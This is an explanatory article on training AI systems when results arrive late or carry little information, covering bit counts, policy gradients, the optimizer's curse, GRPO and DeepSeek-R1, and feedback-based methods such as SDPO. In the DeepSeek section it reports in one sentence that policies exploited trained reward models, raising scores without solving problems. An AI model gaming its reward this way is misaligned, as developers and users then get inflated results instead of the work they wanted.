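# Optimising AI systems when results are delayed or coarse

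## Why late and coarse results make a system hard to improve

Engineers improve an AI system by changing something, measuring the result, and keeping the change if the result is better. Often a program does this automatically, adjusting the numbers inside a model (its parameters) thousands of times to raise a score. Both methods depend on measurement, but for many of the things people now want from AI, the measurement comes late or carries very little information. An AI agent may spend a day rewriting software before anyone can run it. A company that changes how its chatbot answers finds out months later whether customers stayed.

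Four terms recur, and a driving school illustrates each. The *outcome* is the final quality one wants to improve, measured at the end of the run or period that matters. For the school, that is how safely its pupils drive in the years after they leave. *Delay* is the time between a decision and the measurement of its outcome. The school needs several years of accident records to judge this month's lessons. A *coarse signal* is a measurement with few possible values for a long and complicated piece of work, such as a driving test's pass or fail. A *surrogate* is any measure or trained estimator that somebody optimises in place of the outcome. If the school pays its instructors by the pass rate, the pass rate is its surrogate, and instructors can raise it by drilling pupils on the roads around the test centre, which may do nothing for safety.

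A coarse signal can still measure the outcome itself. For example, if people only want a program to give the correct answer to a sum, marking the answer right or wrong measures what they want.

When results are late or coarse, developers can learn from the few true results they get, or they can optimise a surrogate that arrives sooner or has more detail. In the first three of the seven cases, developers learn mainly from the true result. They train language models on one right-or-wrong mark per answer, add error messages and critiques to the score, or divide credit for one result among an agent's many decisions. In the other four, they rely on a surrogate: a model of human preferences, an imperfect test, a small training run in place of a large one, or a few weeks of user behaviour in place of a year's.

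### What delay costs

A developer with 1,000 machine-hours can complete ten runs of a task that takes 100 hours per run. If each result is a pass or a fail, the ten together carry at most ten bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They usually carry less, because a system that passes with probability $p$ yields $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ bits per run, which equals one only at $p=0.5$. At a 10% pass rate, each run yields about 0.47 bits, and there is a 35% chance that all ten runs fail, in which case the results don't show which attempts were better.

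Suppose the developer compares two versions of the system using five runs each. If both pass about half the time, the standard error of the difference between their pass rates is 32 percentage points, so a real improvement from 50% to 70% will often go undetected. With one-hour runs, the same budget would allow 500 runs of each version and cut that error to about 3 points. The main appeal of a surrogate is that it makes these extra runs possible. Buying more machines helps only partly, because parallel runs finish together and the developer can't use the result of one to plan the next. More machines also can't shorten a six-month wait to see whether users come back.

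Toby Ord made a similar count for language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. Ord estimated that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits for most of training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model may write more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it gets a single pass or fail, and perhaps a million on the longest agent tasks. Ord quoted Steve Newman's point that progress is slow once a single task takes a month, because the model then learns only one bit per month.

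Ord also gave reasons not to rely too heavily on the count of bits. It is an upper limit on what a model could learn, and real training may fall well short of that limit under either method. Partial credit could let each result carry more information. Some bits are also more useful than others, since success or failure at a task bears directly on that task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of little use to anyone.

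Some experimental evidence fits the count. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes training an eight-billion-parameter model by RL on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that is about 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with about 3 million parameters, while leaving the original parameters unchanged, reached the same peak accuracy as full training. This is what we would expect if there were little to store, but it doesn't prove the information argument, since a modest adjustment might be enough for other reasons.

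RL on language models works, and quickly, even though a pass or fail result carries few bits of information. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an openly speculative essay, accepts the low bit count and explains the success by what the bits are about. Every bit from a pass or fail concerns success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern something else. On this account, RL can sharpen a skill that the model already has in some form, but it provides far too few bits to teach a language from nothing. This seems the right way to reconcile RL's success with the low bit count, since the count limits how much a system can learn from late results but doesn't determine how much it needs to learn.

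### How one final reward trains a policy

A *policy* is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. In language-model training, the policy is the model itself, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and an action is usually the next token. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result. The *reward* is the number that training is meant to increase, and it may be the outcome or a surrogate.

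Policy-gradient methods raise the average reward by small changes to the policy's parameters. Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the probability of action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, $\tau$ for an episode of $T$ actions, $R(\tau)$ for its total reward and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward over episodes. The basic formula, as the Stanford lecture notes *Policy Gradients* derive it, is

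$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

For each action in the episode, the method finds the change in the parameters that would make that action more probable. It adds these changes up, multiplies the sum by the episode's reward, and averages over many episodes. The changes are added because an episode's probability is a product of the probabilities of its actions and of the environment's responses, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. The environment's terms drop out because they don't depend on $\theta$. According to the notes for Stanford CS229, a machine-learning course, the method needs only the observed reward, and the trainer doesn't have to know the formula behind it. The reward can therefore be a pass or fail from a test program.

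In the formula, $R(\tau)$ multiplies the whole sum, so one number scales the update for every action, even actions that had nothing to do with the result. The sample code in OpenAI's *Part 3: Intro to Policy Optimization*, a chapter of its Spinning Up course, has a single line that copies the episode's total reward once for each action taken.

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 two-way choices, each initially a coin flip, and only the first determines whether it succeeds. Success counts as +½ and failure as −½, which is the reward minus its average. Under the formula, with one parameter for each choice, every episode pushes the first choice's parameter by ¼ in the right direction and each of the other 99 by ¼ in a random direction. The random pushes average out over many episodes, but after ten, the average push on each irrelevant parameter is still about 0.08 in size. Together, these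 99 averages form a vector of length 0.79, about three times the useful push of 0.25. After 1,000 episodes, that length falls to 0.08, but at 100 hours per episode, this would take a hundred times the budget above. Working out which decisions caused a result is called *credit assignment*, and agent developers have several methods for it.

OpenAI describes two standard ways to reduce this noise. The first credits each action only with the reward that comes after it, since an action can't affect the past. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because that reward follows every action. The second subtracts a baseline, a number that depends on the situation but not on the action. This leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates much less erratic. The usual baseline is a *value function*, which estimates partway through an episode what the final reward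 will be. Subtracting it leaves the *advantage*, which is how much better an action or answer did than expected at that point. If an agent had a 30% chance of success before it opened the right file and 50% afterwards, the advantage of opening the file was about 0.2. But the value function must itself be learned, usually by a second neural network that trains on the same late rewards.

Developers also need a measure of how far training has moved a policy. They mostly use the *KL divergence*, which for two policies in the same situation is

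$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})=\sum_a \pi_{\text{new}}(a)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}.$$

The KL divergence of the new policy from the old one is zero when the two agree. If the old policy split its probability evenly between two actions and the new one splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 with natural logarithms. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward, partly because a surrogate that was accurate for the old policy's behaviour may be inaccurate for very different behaviour.

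### Noise and bias

An estimate can differ from the outcome because of *noise*, which varies from one measurement to the next, or *bias*, which stays the same however often one measures. In driving tests, some examiners are stricter than others, which adds noise, and holding every test in daylight adds bias because night driving is never tested. Averaging $k$ independent measurements divides the typical noise by $\sqrt{k}$ but does not reduce the bias.

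Suppose a single true result has noise with a standard deviation of 1 and no bias, while a surrogate has the same noise per measurement plus a bias of 0.5, but can be measured 100 times. The averaged surrogate has a typical error of 0.51, nearly all of it from bias. One true result has a typical error of 1, three averaged together 0.58, and four 0.50. The surrogate is therefore the better choice unless the developer can get at least four true results. In practice the bias is rarely known, because measuring it also requires true results, which are scarce.

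*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* draws the same distinction for training methods as a whole, arguing that more compute or data can reduce variance but cannot remove bias, so crude but unbiased methods tend to do best at large scale. This holds when results are plentiful, but it is less useful to someone who gets only ten results.

If the only question is which candidate to pick, a bias matters only when it favours some candidates over others, such as longer answers, because a bias that is equal for all candidates doesn't change their ranking.

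### Picking the best of 100 noisy estimates

The simplest way to use an estimate is *best-of-N*, which means producing N candidates and keeping the one that scores highest. The candidates might be answers to a question, versions of a program or settings for a training run. Even if the estimates are unbiased, noise in them makes the winner's score too high on average.

Suppose 100 candidates have true qualities drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and each estimate of quality adds an independent error from the same distribution. With perfect information, one would pick the best candidate, whose quality averages 2.51, a figure that the approximations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reproduce. The estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest estimate averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55. The true quality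 of the candidate with that estimate averages exactly half as much, about 1.77.

The half comes from a general formula. Let true quality $q$ have mean zero and variance $s^2$, and let the estimate be $x=q+\varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ is independent of $q$ and has variance $e^2$. Look for a fraction $b$ that leaves no covariance between $q-bx$ and $x$. The covariance of $q$ with $x$ is $s^2$ and the variance of $x$ is $s^2+e^2$, so $b$ must satisfy $s^2-b(s^2+e^2)=0$. For normal variables zero covariance means independence, so the leftover $q-bx$ averages zero whatever value $x$ takes, and

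$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid x]=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,x.$$

The fraction is the *shrinkage factor*. Best-of-N selects using only the estimates, so the formula holds for the winner as it does for any other candidate. With $s=e=1$ the factor is ½, and 3.55 shrinks to 1.77. The best of 16 standard normal draws also averages 1.77, so choosing from 100 candidates with this much noise does no better on average than choosing from 16 without noise.

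With a fixed budget there is a choice between more candidates and better measurements. If 100 measurements are all one can afford and candidates cost nothing to produce, the same model gives these averages:

| Candidates | Measurements of each | Top estimate | True quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.84 |
| 25 | 4 | 2.20 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.61 | 1.47 |

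The quality of the pick hardly changes over the first three rows, while the overstatement falls from 1.77 to 0.44. These results assume that errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality. Heavy-tailed or systematic errors can do far more damage.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect and showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that does not assume a normal distribution. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best candidate's estimate, and the winner's true quality is at most that candidate's. The winner's overstatement is therefore at least as large as the truly best candidate's, which averages zero when estimates are unbiased.

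In Smith and Winkler's example, three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The top estimate averages 0.85, or 1.54 with ten options. Real differences between the options reduce this gap between the top estimate and its true value, called the expected disappointment, though by less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in the simulation, which raised the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when the three true values are one standard deviation apart.

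The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is a fault in the forecast, and that the decision to pick the top score may still be perfectly sound. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates the overstatement of the winner's value from the *regret*, the shortfall against the best available choice, which depends only on which option one picked. In the 100-candidate example the regret is about 0.7, and no better use of the same estimates would reduce it, because shrinking them all by the same factor leaves their order unchanged.

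Shrinkage can change the ranking of candidates when some estimates are noisier than others. With $s=1$, an estimate of 3 with error variance 4 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6, so the candidate with the lower original estimate is the better choice. *SAGE* (2026), a study of prompt improvement through live tests on users, applied this kind of shrinkage to 19 candidates and found that the noise exceeded the real spread between them, so the corrections were large.

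Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how far scores on a small test set overstate accuracy when a language model improves its own instructions. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on the test set, which stayed the same throughout. Hu and Tang then checked the results on 600 separate items. With 16 items in the test set, the final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points; with 256 items, it did so by 1 to 5. Larger test sets led to larger true gains on a question-classification task but not on grade-school maths. None of the stricter acceptance rules they tried did better than keeping whichever instruction scored higher. Scoring the first and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection removed the bias in the reported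 gain on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

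## DeepSeek-R1 and training on one right-or-wrong mark per answer

When a coarse signal measures the outcome itself, developers can train on it directly. The clearest case is a maths problem with a known answer. The model writes thousands of words of reasoning, a program compares the final answer with the correct one, and the reward is 1 or 0. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can gain from such rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025, later published in *Nature*). Its main experiment produced R1-Zero, which went straight from pre-training to RL without first imitating solutions written by people. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on right-or-wrong rewards as widely used wherever tasks give clear external feedback, including mathematics and software engineering.

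### Comparing answers to the same question

DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The usual method until then, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a value function, a network typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the final reward gets harder to predict from a half-written answer as reasoning gets longer, because a model that checks its own work may contradict what it wrote earlier. GRPO drops the value function and uses the average mark of several answers to the same question as its baseline.

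Training on one question goes as follows:

1. The current policy writes a group of $G$ answers, here eight.
2. A program marks each answer $r_i=1$ if it is right and $r_i=0$ if it is wrong. Suppose two are right.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's mean mark, 2/8 = 0.25. This leaves 0.75 for a right answer and −0.25 for a wrong one.
4. The trainer divides by the standard deviation of the marks, $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}=0.433$. Each right answer now has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58.
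5. The trainer adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of right answers become more probable and the tokens of wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages.

In symbols, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes the false starts in a right answer more likely, along with the step that solved the problem. When an agent makes hundreds of decisions, developers often try to divide the credit more finely.

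The fifth step has a built-in limit. For each token, the trainer raises the quantity

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" keeps $\rho$ between the two bounds. In a right answer this quantity stops growing once $\rho$ passes $1+\varepsilon$, so one lucky answer can't change the policy without limit. In a wrong answer the push stops once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 for the first RL stage of the final R1 model, a very loose limit that let a token become eleven times as probable. Zhu and colleagues used an upper bound of only 1.28. The original algorithm also subtracts a small multiple of the KL divergence from a reference policy.

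The advantages depend on how many of the eight answers are right. The last column gives the information in each mark, calculated with the entropy formula from the first section.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer | Bits per mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.54 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.81 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
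| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.81 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

If all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every mark equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025) adds a small constant to the denominator, which makes all the advantages zero. The group takes as much computing time as any other, but its marks don't change the policy.

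This is why very hard questions are nearly useless for this kind of training. If a model succeeds 0.1% of the time, the chance that a group of eight answers contains a success is $1-0.999^8$, or 0.8%. The model needs 1,000 answers on average for each success, which is 10 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per answer. Groups of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, would still contain a success only 6% of the time. If a model succeeds 15.6% of the time, however, about 93% of its groups of 16 would contain both right and wrong answers.

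DeepSeek compared GRPO with PPO on competition maths problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default value of $\lambda$, but nearly as well after tuning. This setting controls how far PPO relies on the value function's later estimates instead of the actual final reward. PPO did best at $\lambda=1$, where it uses the actual reward and keeps the value function only as a baseline. The experiment shows that GRPO gets about the same result as PPO with less tuning and without a second large network, but not that it learns more from each mark. It also shows that PPO did worse when it relied more on the learned estimates.

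### What R1-Zero gained

*DeepSeekMath* first tested GRPO on a seven-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked solutions. The model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on grade-school problems. In that trial, a trained reward model scored the answers. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reward model with fixed rules because the company had seen policies exploit trained reward models during large-scale RL, raising their scores without solving the problems.

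R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A program marked maths by comparing the final answer with a reference, and code by running test cases, which can occasionally pass a faulty program. A second reward of equal weight went to answers that put their reasoning between the required markers. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the model produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates. Training took about 198 hours on 512 processors, and DeepSeek puts the cost at $202,000, not counting the base model.

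Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of MATH, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers also got much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although the model was not explicitly rewarded for checking its work.

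The marks may not account for all of this gain. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped, so some of the improvement came from allowing longer answers. The training data may also have included the test questions. The 2024 contest took place before the base model's data ended in July 2024, and DeepSeek's filter, which removed text that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, could not catch paraphrases. But the final R1 model, which got further training, solved 75% of the 2025 contest, held after its release, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the gain.

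The starting model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek first tried the same approach on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers grew longer and more repetitive. Models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. But Qwen2-Math-7B, a different 7-billion-parameter model that had specialised in mathematics before RL began, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 updates, compared with 7.9% for the version its own developers had tuned to follow instructions. What a model can already do some of the time seems to matter more than its size, though DeepSeek didn't run an experiment that separates the two.

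R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English in the same answer and often wrote reasoning that was hard to read. DeepSeek therefore trained the released R1 first on thousands of readable examples, then with RL, then on more examples, then with more RL. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, only slightly higher than R1-Zero, but the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from R1-Zero's 24.7% to 87.6%.

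Delays limited what DeepSeek could train. R1-Zero wrote 8,192 answers at a time, enough for 16 updates, so by the figures above a new batch of results arrived roughly every 18 minutes. Results came more slowly in software engineering, where each attempt needs a long test run, so DeepSeek did little large-scale RL on it. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, compared with 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. The gap was wider on AIME 2024, where R1 scored 79.8% and V3 scored 39.2%. A failed test run also prints error messages that could help a model, but a mark of 0 doesn't include that information.

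### How the recipe has changed

Developers have kept GRPO's comparison of answers within a group and changed much of the rest. *AgentMath*, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) all drop the KL penalty. This makes sense when the mark is the outcome itself, because the mark stays accurate however far the policy moves. Without the penalty, the model is freer to try unfamiliar approaches.

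*Reasoning Curriculum* uses a variant named DAPO, which trains only on groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. It also drops the reward for format, on the grounds that it can hinder exploration.

Another variant, Dr. GRPO, removes two divisions from the original formula, as *DRA-GRPO* (2025) explains. Dividing by the length of the answer weakens the penalty on long wrong answers, because each token of a 10,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the push that each token of a 1,000-token one gets. Dividing by the standard deviation gives relatively more weight to groups where success is rare or nearly certain. A single success among eight has an advantage of 2.65 with this division and 0.875 without it, while a success in an evenly split group has 1.00 with it and 0.50 without. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three methods by how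 they use the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO leaves it out, and DAPO discards the groups where it is zero.

Researchers were still comparing new methods with GRPO in October 2026. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) adds a signal based on how much the answers in a group agree. On five sets of maths problems, this raised single-attempt accuracy by 6.0 percentage points over GRPO, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.6. The share of problems solved at least once in four attempts rose by only 2.1 points, from 66.2% to 68.3%. The method seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. The models compared had about 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large ones.

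### Steering the pass rate towards one half

A group of eight attempts gives the most information when four succeed. Zhu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, built a training method around this for software engineering tasks. One update of a 14-billion-parameter model on these tasks took about 27 minutes, and many groups had only one success or only one failure, which gives little more than half the information of an even split.

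Three other measures also peak at one half. The probability that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8,$$

which comes to 99.2% at a pass rate $p$ of one half, 90% at a quarter and 66% at an eighth. The number of success–failure pairs that one can compare is $k(8-k)$ for $k$ successes, which gives 16 pairs at four successes, 12 at two and 7 at one. The average squared advantage, a rough measure of how hard a group pushes on the policy, is proportional to the same product.

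That last measure depends on the training recipe. Zhu and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. With that division, the average squared advantage is exactly 1 in every mixed group, so a group with one success affects training as strongly as an evenly split one, despite having much less evidence. The other three measures hold under either recipe.

The method, Prefix Sampling, changes where the model starts. Suppose one of eight attempts at a task succeeded. The trainer replays the first part of that attempt, rerunning the saved commands to restore the files and tool outputs, and the model makes eight new attempts from that point. If seven of the eight succeeded, the trainer instead replays the first part of the failed attempt, and the model has to recover from it. Only the tokens the model writes after the replayed part count in the update, so it gets no credit or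 blame for the replayed part.

A small control program sets how much of the saved attempt to replay, starting at half. It moves the cut by five percentage points whenever the running average pass rate leaves the 47% to 53% range, and it keeps separate settings for groups with one, two, six and seven successes. In a maths run with a four-billion-parameter model, the setting for groups with one success had reached 90% by the time training scores matched the baseline's best. On those problems, the model needed nine-tenths of a correct solution to succeed about half the time, so it was trained on only the last tenth.

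Zhu and colleagues compared this with a baseline that used the same data and number of attempts per task and already discarded uniform groups. Each score below is an average over eight evaluations. The hours are how long each method took to reach the baseline's best score or come within evaluation noise of it.

| Model and test | Baseline's best score | Prefix Sampling's best score | Hours, baseline | Hours, Prefix Sampling |
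|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, SWE-bench Verified | 42.6% | 42.2% | 268 | 173 |
| Qwen3-14B, SWE-bench Verified | 27.4% | 29.5% | 133 | 66 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 67.9% | 45 | 37 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 66.5% | 66.2% | 50 | 30 |

The method mostly makes training faster. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reached a higher best score than the baseline, by 2.1 points. Zhu and colleagues also report gaps of up to 10.8 points, but those compare the two methods at the same update, when the baseline was still improving. The repeated evaluations measure how much one trained model's score varies, so they can't show how much a second training run would differ.

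Tests on the smallest model give some idea of where the speedup came from. The baseline's training score peaked after 211 updates. Replaying a fixed half of each saved attempt cut this to 131, and adjusting the amount replayed cut it to 110. Adjusting the amount but helping only on hard tasks took 186 updates, so making easy tasks harder contributed a good deal to the speedup.

Two details make it less certain that the 50% pass rate is the cause. The replayed groups averaged about 50%, but 27% of them were all successes or all failures, and only 29% had three, four or five successes. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, those shares would be 0.8% and 71%. Many of the replayed beginnings must therefore have nearly settled the result. The method also gives extra attempts only to tasks that have already produced both a success and a failure, and none of the tested versions retries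 those tasks from the beginning, so some of the benefit may come simply from making more attempts at tasks of middling difficulty.

A 50% pass rate helps a model learn efficiently from each attempt, but developers often have other goals, since a user may need a system that succeeds 99% of the time. At that rate, all eight answers in a group are correct 92% of the time, and each mark carries only 0.08 bits of information. Yet a model may need to practise tasks it already does well to become reliable at them, a difficulty Toby Ord raises in a footnote to his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

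### How far a few bits can go

Ord's essay is mainly about the bit count from the first section, which is about 3 bits per token late in pre-training and less than one bit per episode in RL. The pre-training figure starts at 16 bits, then falls to about 11 once the model has learned how common each token is, and to about 3 once it also uses the preceding text. Ord checks the 3 bits against rough figures for GPT-4, with $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training text. Such a model has about $3\times10^{13}$ bits of storage, or 3 bits per token. The agreement is reassuring but weak, because the storage figure is the total capacity of the parameters, and a model may not fill it all with useful information. Ord suspects that waste in learning and waste in storage happen to cancel.

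Ord bases his figure of 10,000 tokens per RL episode on DeepSeek's published answer lengths, since the first R1 used about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem. His figure of a million tokens for the longest agent tasks is a guess, because the big laboratories don't publish their episode lengths. If pre-training provides 3 bits per token, it offers at least 30,000 times as much information per token as RL with 10,000-token episodes, and at least 3 million times as much as RL with million-token episodes. Ord's own headline range is lower, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

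Over its complete training run, R1-Zero received 5.3 million right-or-wrong marks, which carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. The marks for format could at most double that. At 3 bits per token, the base model's pre-training text provided about 44 trillion bits, some eight million times as many as the right-or-wrong marks. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 62 percentage points. The 3 bits per token is an estimate, but the number of marks and the gain in accuracy are measured, so a very small amount of information can be enough for a large improvement in one area.

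Ord's caveats, given in the first section, allow for this. He also doubts that partial credit would add more than a few useful bits per episode, however finely it grades the work. He still thinks a gap of this size probably has practical effects, and his best guess is that the model loses breadth. He hypothesises that RL can make a model very good at the tasks it trains on, while the thousands of unrelated skills that improved together during pre-training stop improving.

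The speculative reply from the first section, that the few bits in RL all concern success at the task, also rests on a claim about noise. The claim is that pre-training contains lessons about solving problems, but lessons about everything else obscure them, and RL picks out the small part that matters. The analogy is to late pre-training, when trainers cut the size of the updates and the model's predictions suddenly improve because noise had been hiding finer distinctions. The reply doesn't include an experiment that measures signal and noise in the two kinds of training.

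The reply's claim that RL works better than training a model to imitate its own successful answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Imitation gives a signal at every token, so it should work much better than RL if bits per token determined the result. But the model wrote those answers itself, so the only new information is that they passed, which is the same single mark that RL uses. Imitation also leaves out the failed answers, which GRPO uses. The comparison therefore fits Ord's count, as long as the count includes only information the model did not already have.

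The reply's claim that a few bits are enough only for a model that starts out strong is better supported. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1%. Showing it that answer conveys about 10 bits, while marking one of its own attempts right or wrong conveys 0.011 bits on average. DeepSeek's failed runs with small models fit this argument, though those models may also have failed for other reasons, such as their tendency to repeat themselves. On this view, the stages before RL serve to raise the success rate until groups of attempts contain both successes and failures, and to leave only a small change for RL to make.

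Despite their dispute, both sides expect RL to improve a narrow set of tasks and do little for the rest. R1-Zero offers some early evidence. Compared with its base model, it fell from 58.6% to 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and hardly changed on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. But it rose from 20.1% to 30.3% on SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions. The gains were very uneven, but they weren't confined to mathematics and code. The comparison can't settle whether RL makes a model less broadly capable, because it covers only one model and a base model responds differently to test instructions.

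DeepSeek's work with smaller models shows that more information per token can improve training when that information is new to the model. The company trained a 32-billion-parameter model by RL for over 10,000 updates, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size trained to imitate about 800,000 answers produced with R1 reached 72.6%. Those answers contain roughly 4 billion tokens, each a target to imitate, and the training took far less computing. But this method needs a stronger model to imitate, and DeepSeek had made its stronger model by RL.

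## Learning from error messages and critiques as well as a score

The error message from a failed program typically names the error, the line where it happened and the input that caused it. GRPO uses only the program's score of 0, but in 2026 several research groups published methods that also train a model on the text of the message.

### How SDPO uses an error message

Distillation means training one model to match another's token probabilities, and it normally requires a stronger model as the teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) proposed Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher is instead the same model with the feedback added to its prompt. This relies on the model often being able to recognise a mistake once it is pointed out, even if it couldn't avoid making it.

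They illustrate the method with a very short program:

1. A user asks the model Qwen3-8B for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n.
2. The model writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`. A Python range stops just before its second number, so this list includes n.
3. The feedback is "Don't include n."
4. The trainer gives the same model the question and the feedback, then runs it over its original answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. At each position, the trainer records how probable each possible next token has become.
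5. Most probabilities hardly change. The large changes come where the program sets the end of the range.
6. The trainer adjusts the parameters so that the model, without the feedback, gives probabilities closer to the ones it gave with it.

Write $x$ for the question, $f$ for the feedback and $y_{<t}$ for the answer up to position $t$. The advantage of a possible next token $v$ is

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

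Suppose, with invented numbers, that after `range(1, n` the model gave the plus sign a probability of 95% and a closing bracket 5%, and that the feedback changes these to 10% and 90%. The plus sign has an advantage of −2.25 and the bracket +2.89, while a token whose probability stays the same has an advantage of zero. GRPO would give every token in the failed program the same negative advantage and the bracket none, because the model never wrote it. SDPO also adds little time, since a computer can score all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel but has to generate a new answer one token at a time.

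The teacher's prompt leaves out the failed attempt, because including it made the teacher repeat the same failure more often and cut the trained model's accuracy on programming problems from 48.3% to 44.5%. The teacher also has to change slowly. When it used the model's latest parameters directly, the best accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 49.3% when it used a moving average of past parameters.

If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the trainer can put that attempt in the teacher's prompt as a worked solution. SDPO can therefore train on tasks that return only a score, as long as at least one attempt in the group succeeds.

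### What SDPO gained

The main test used LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO passed GRPO's final score after a quarter as many attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version of SDPO that averages the advantages into one number per answer, which removes the finer credit assignment but keeps the information in the feedback. This version still beat GRPO, though by less, so both the feedback and the finer credit assignment contributed. After 60 updates, training on error messages alone gave 39.9%, on successful attempts alone 42.6%, and on both 48.3%.

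On science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was a score, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67% across two models and five subjects. The largest gain was in chemistry, where Olmo3-7B reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with the better of two GRPO versions. GRPO did better in biology with both models.

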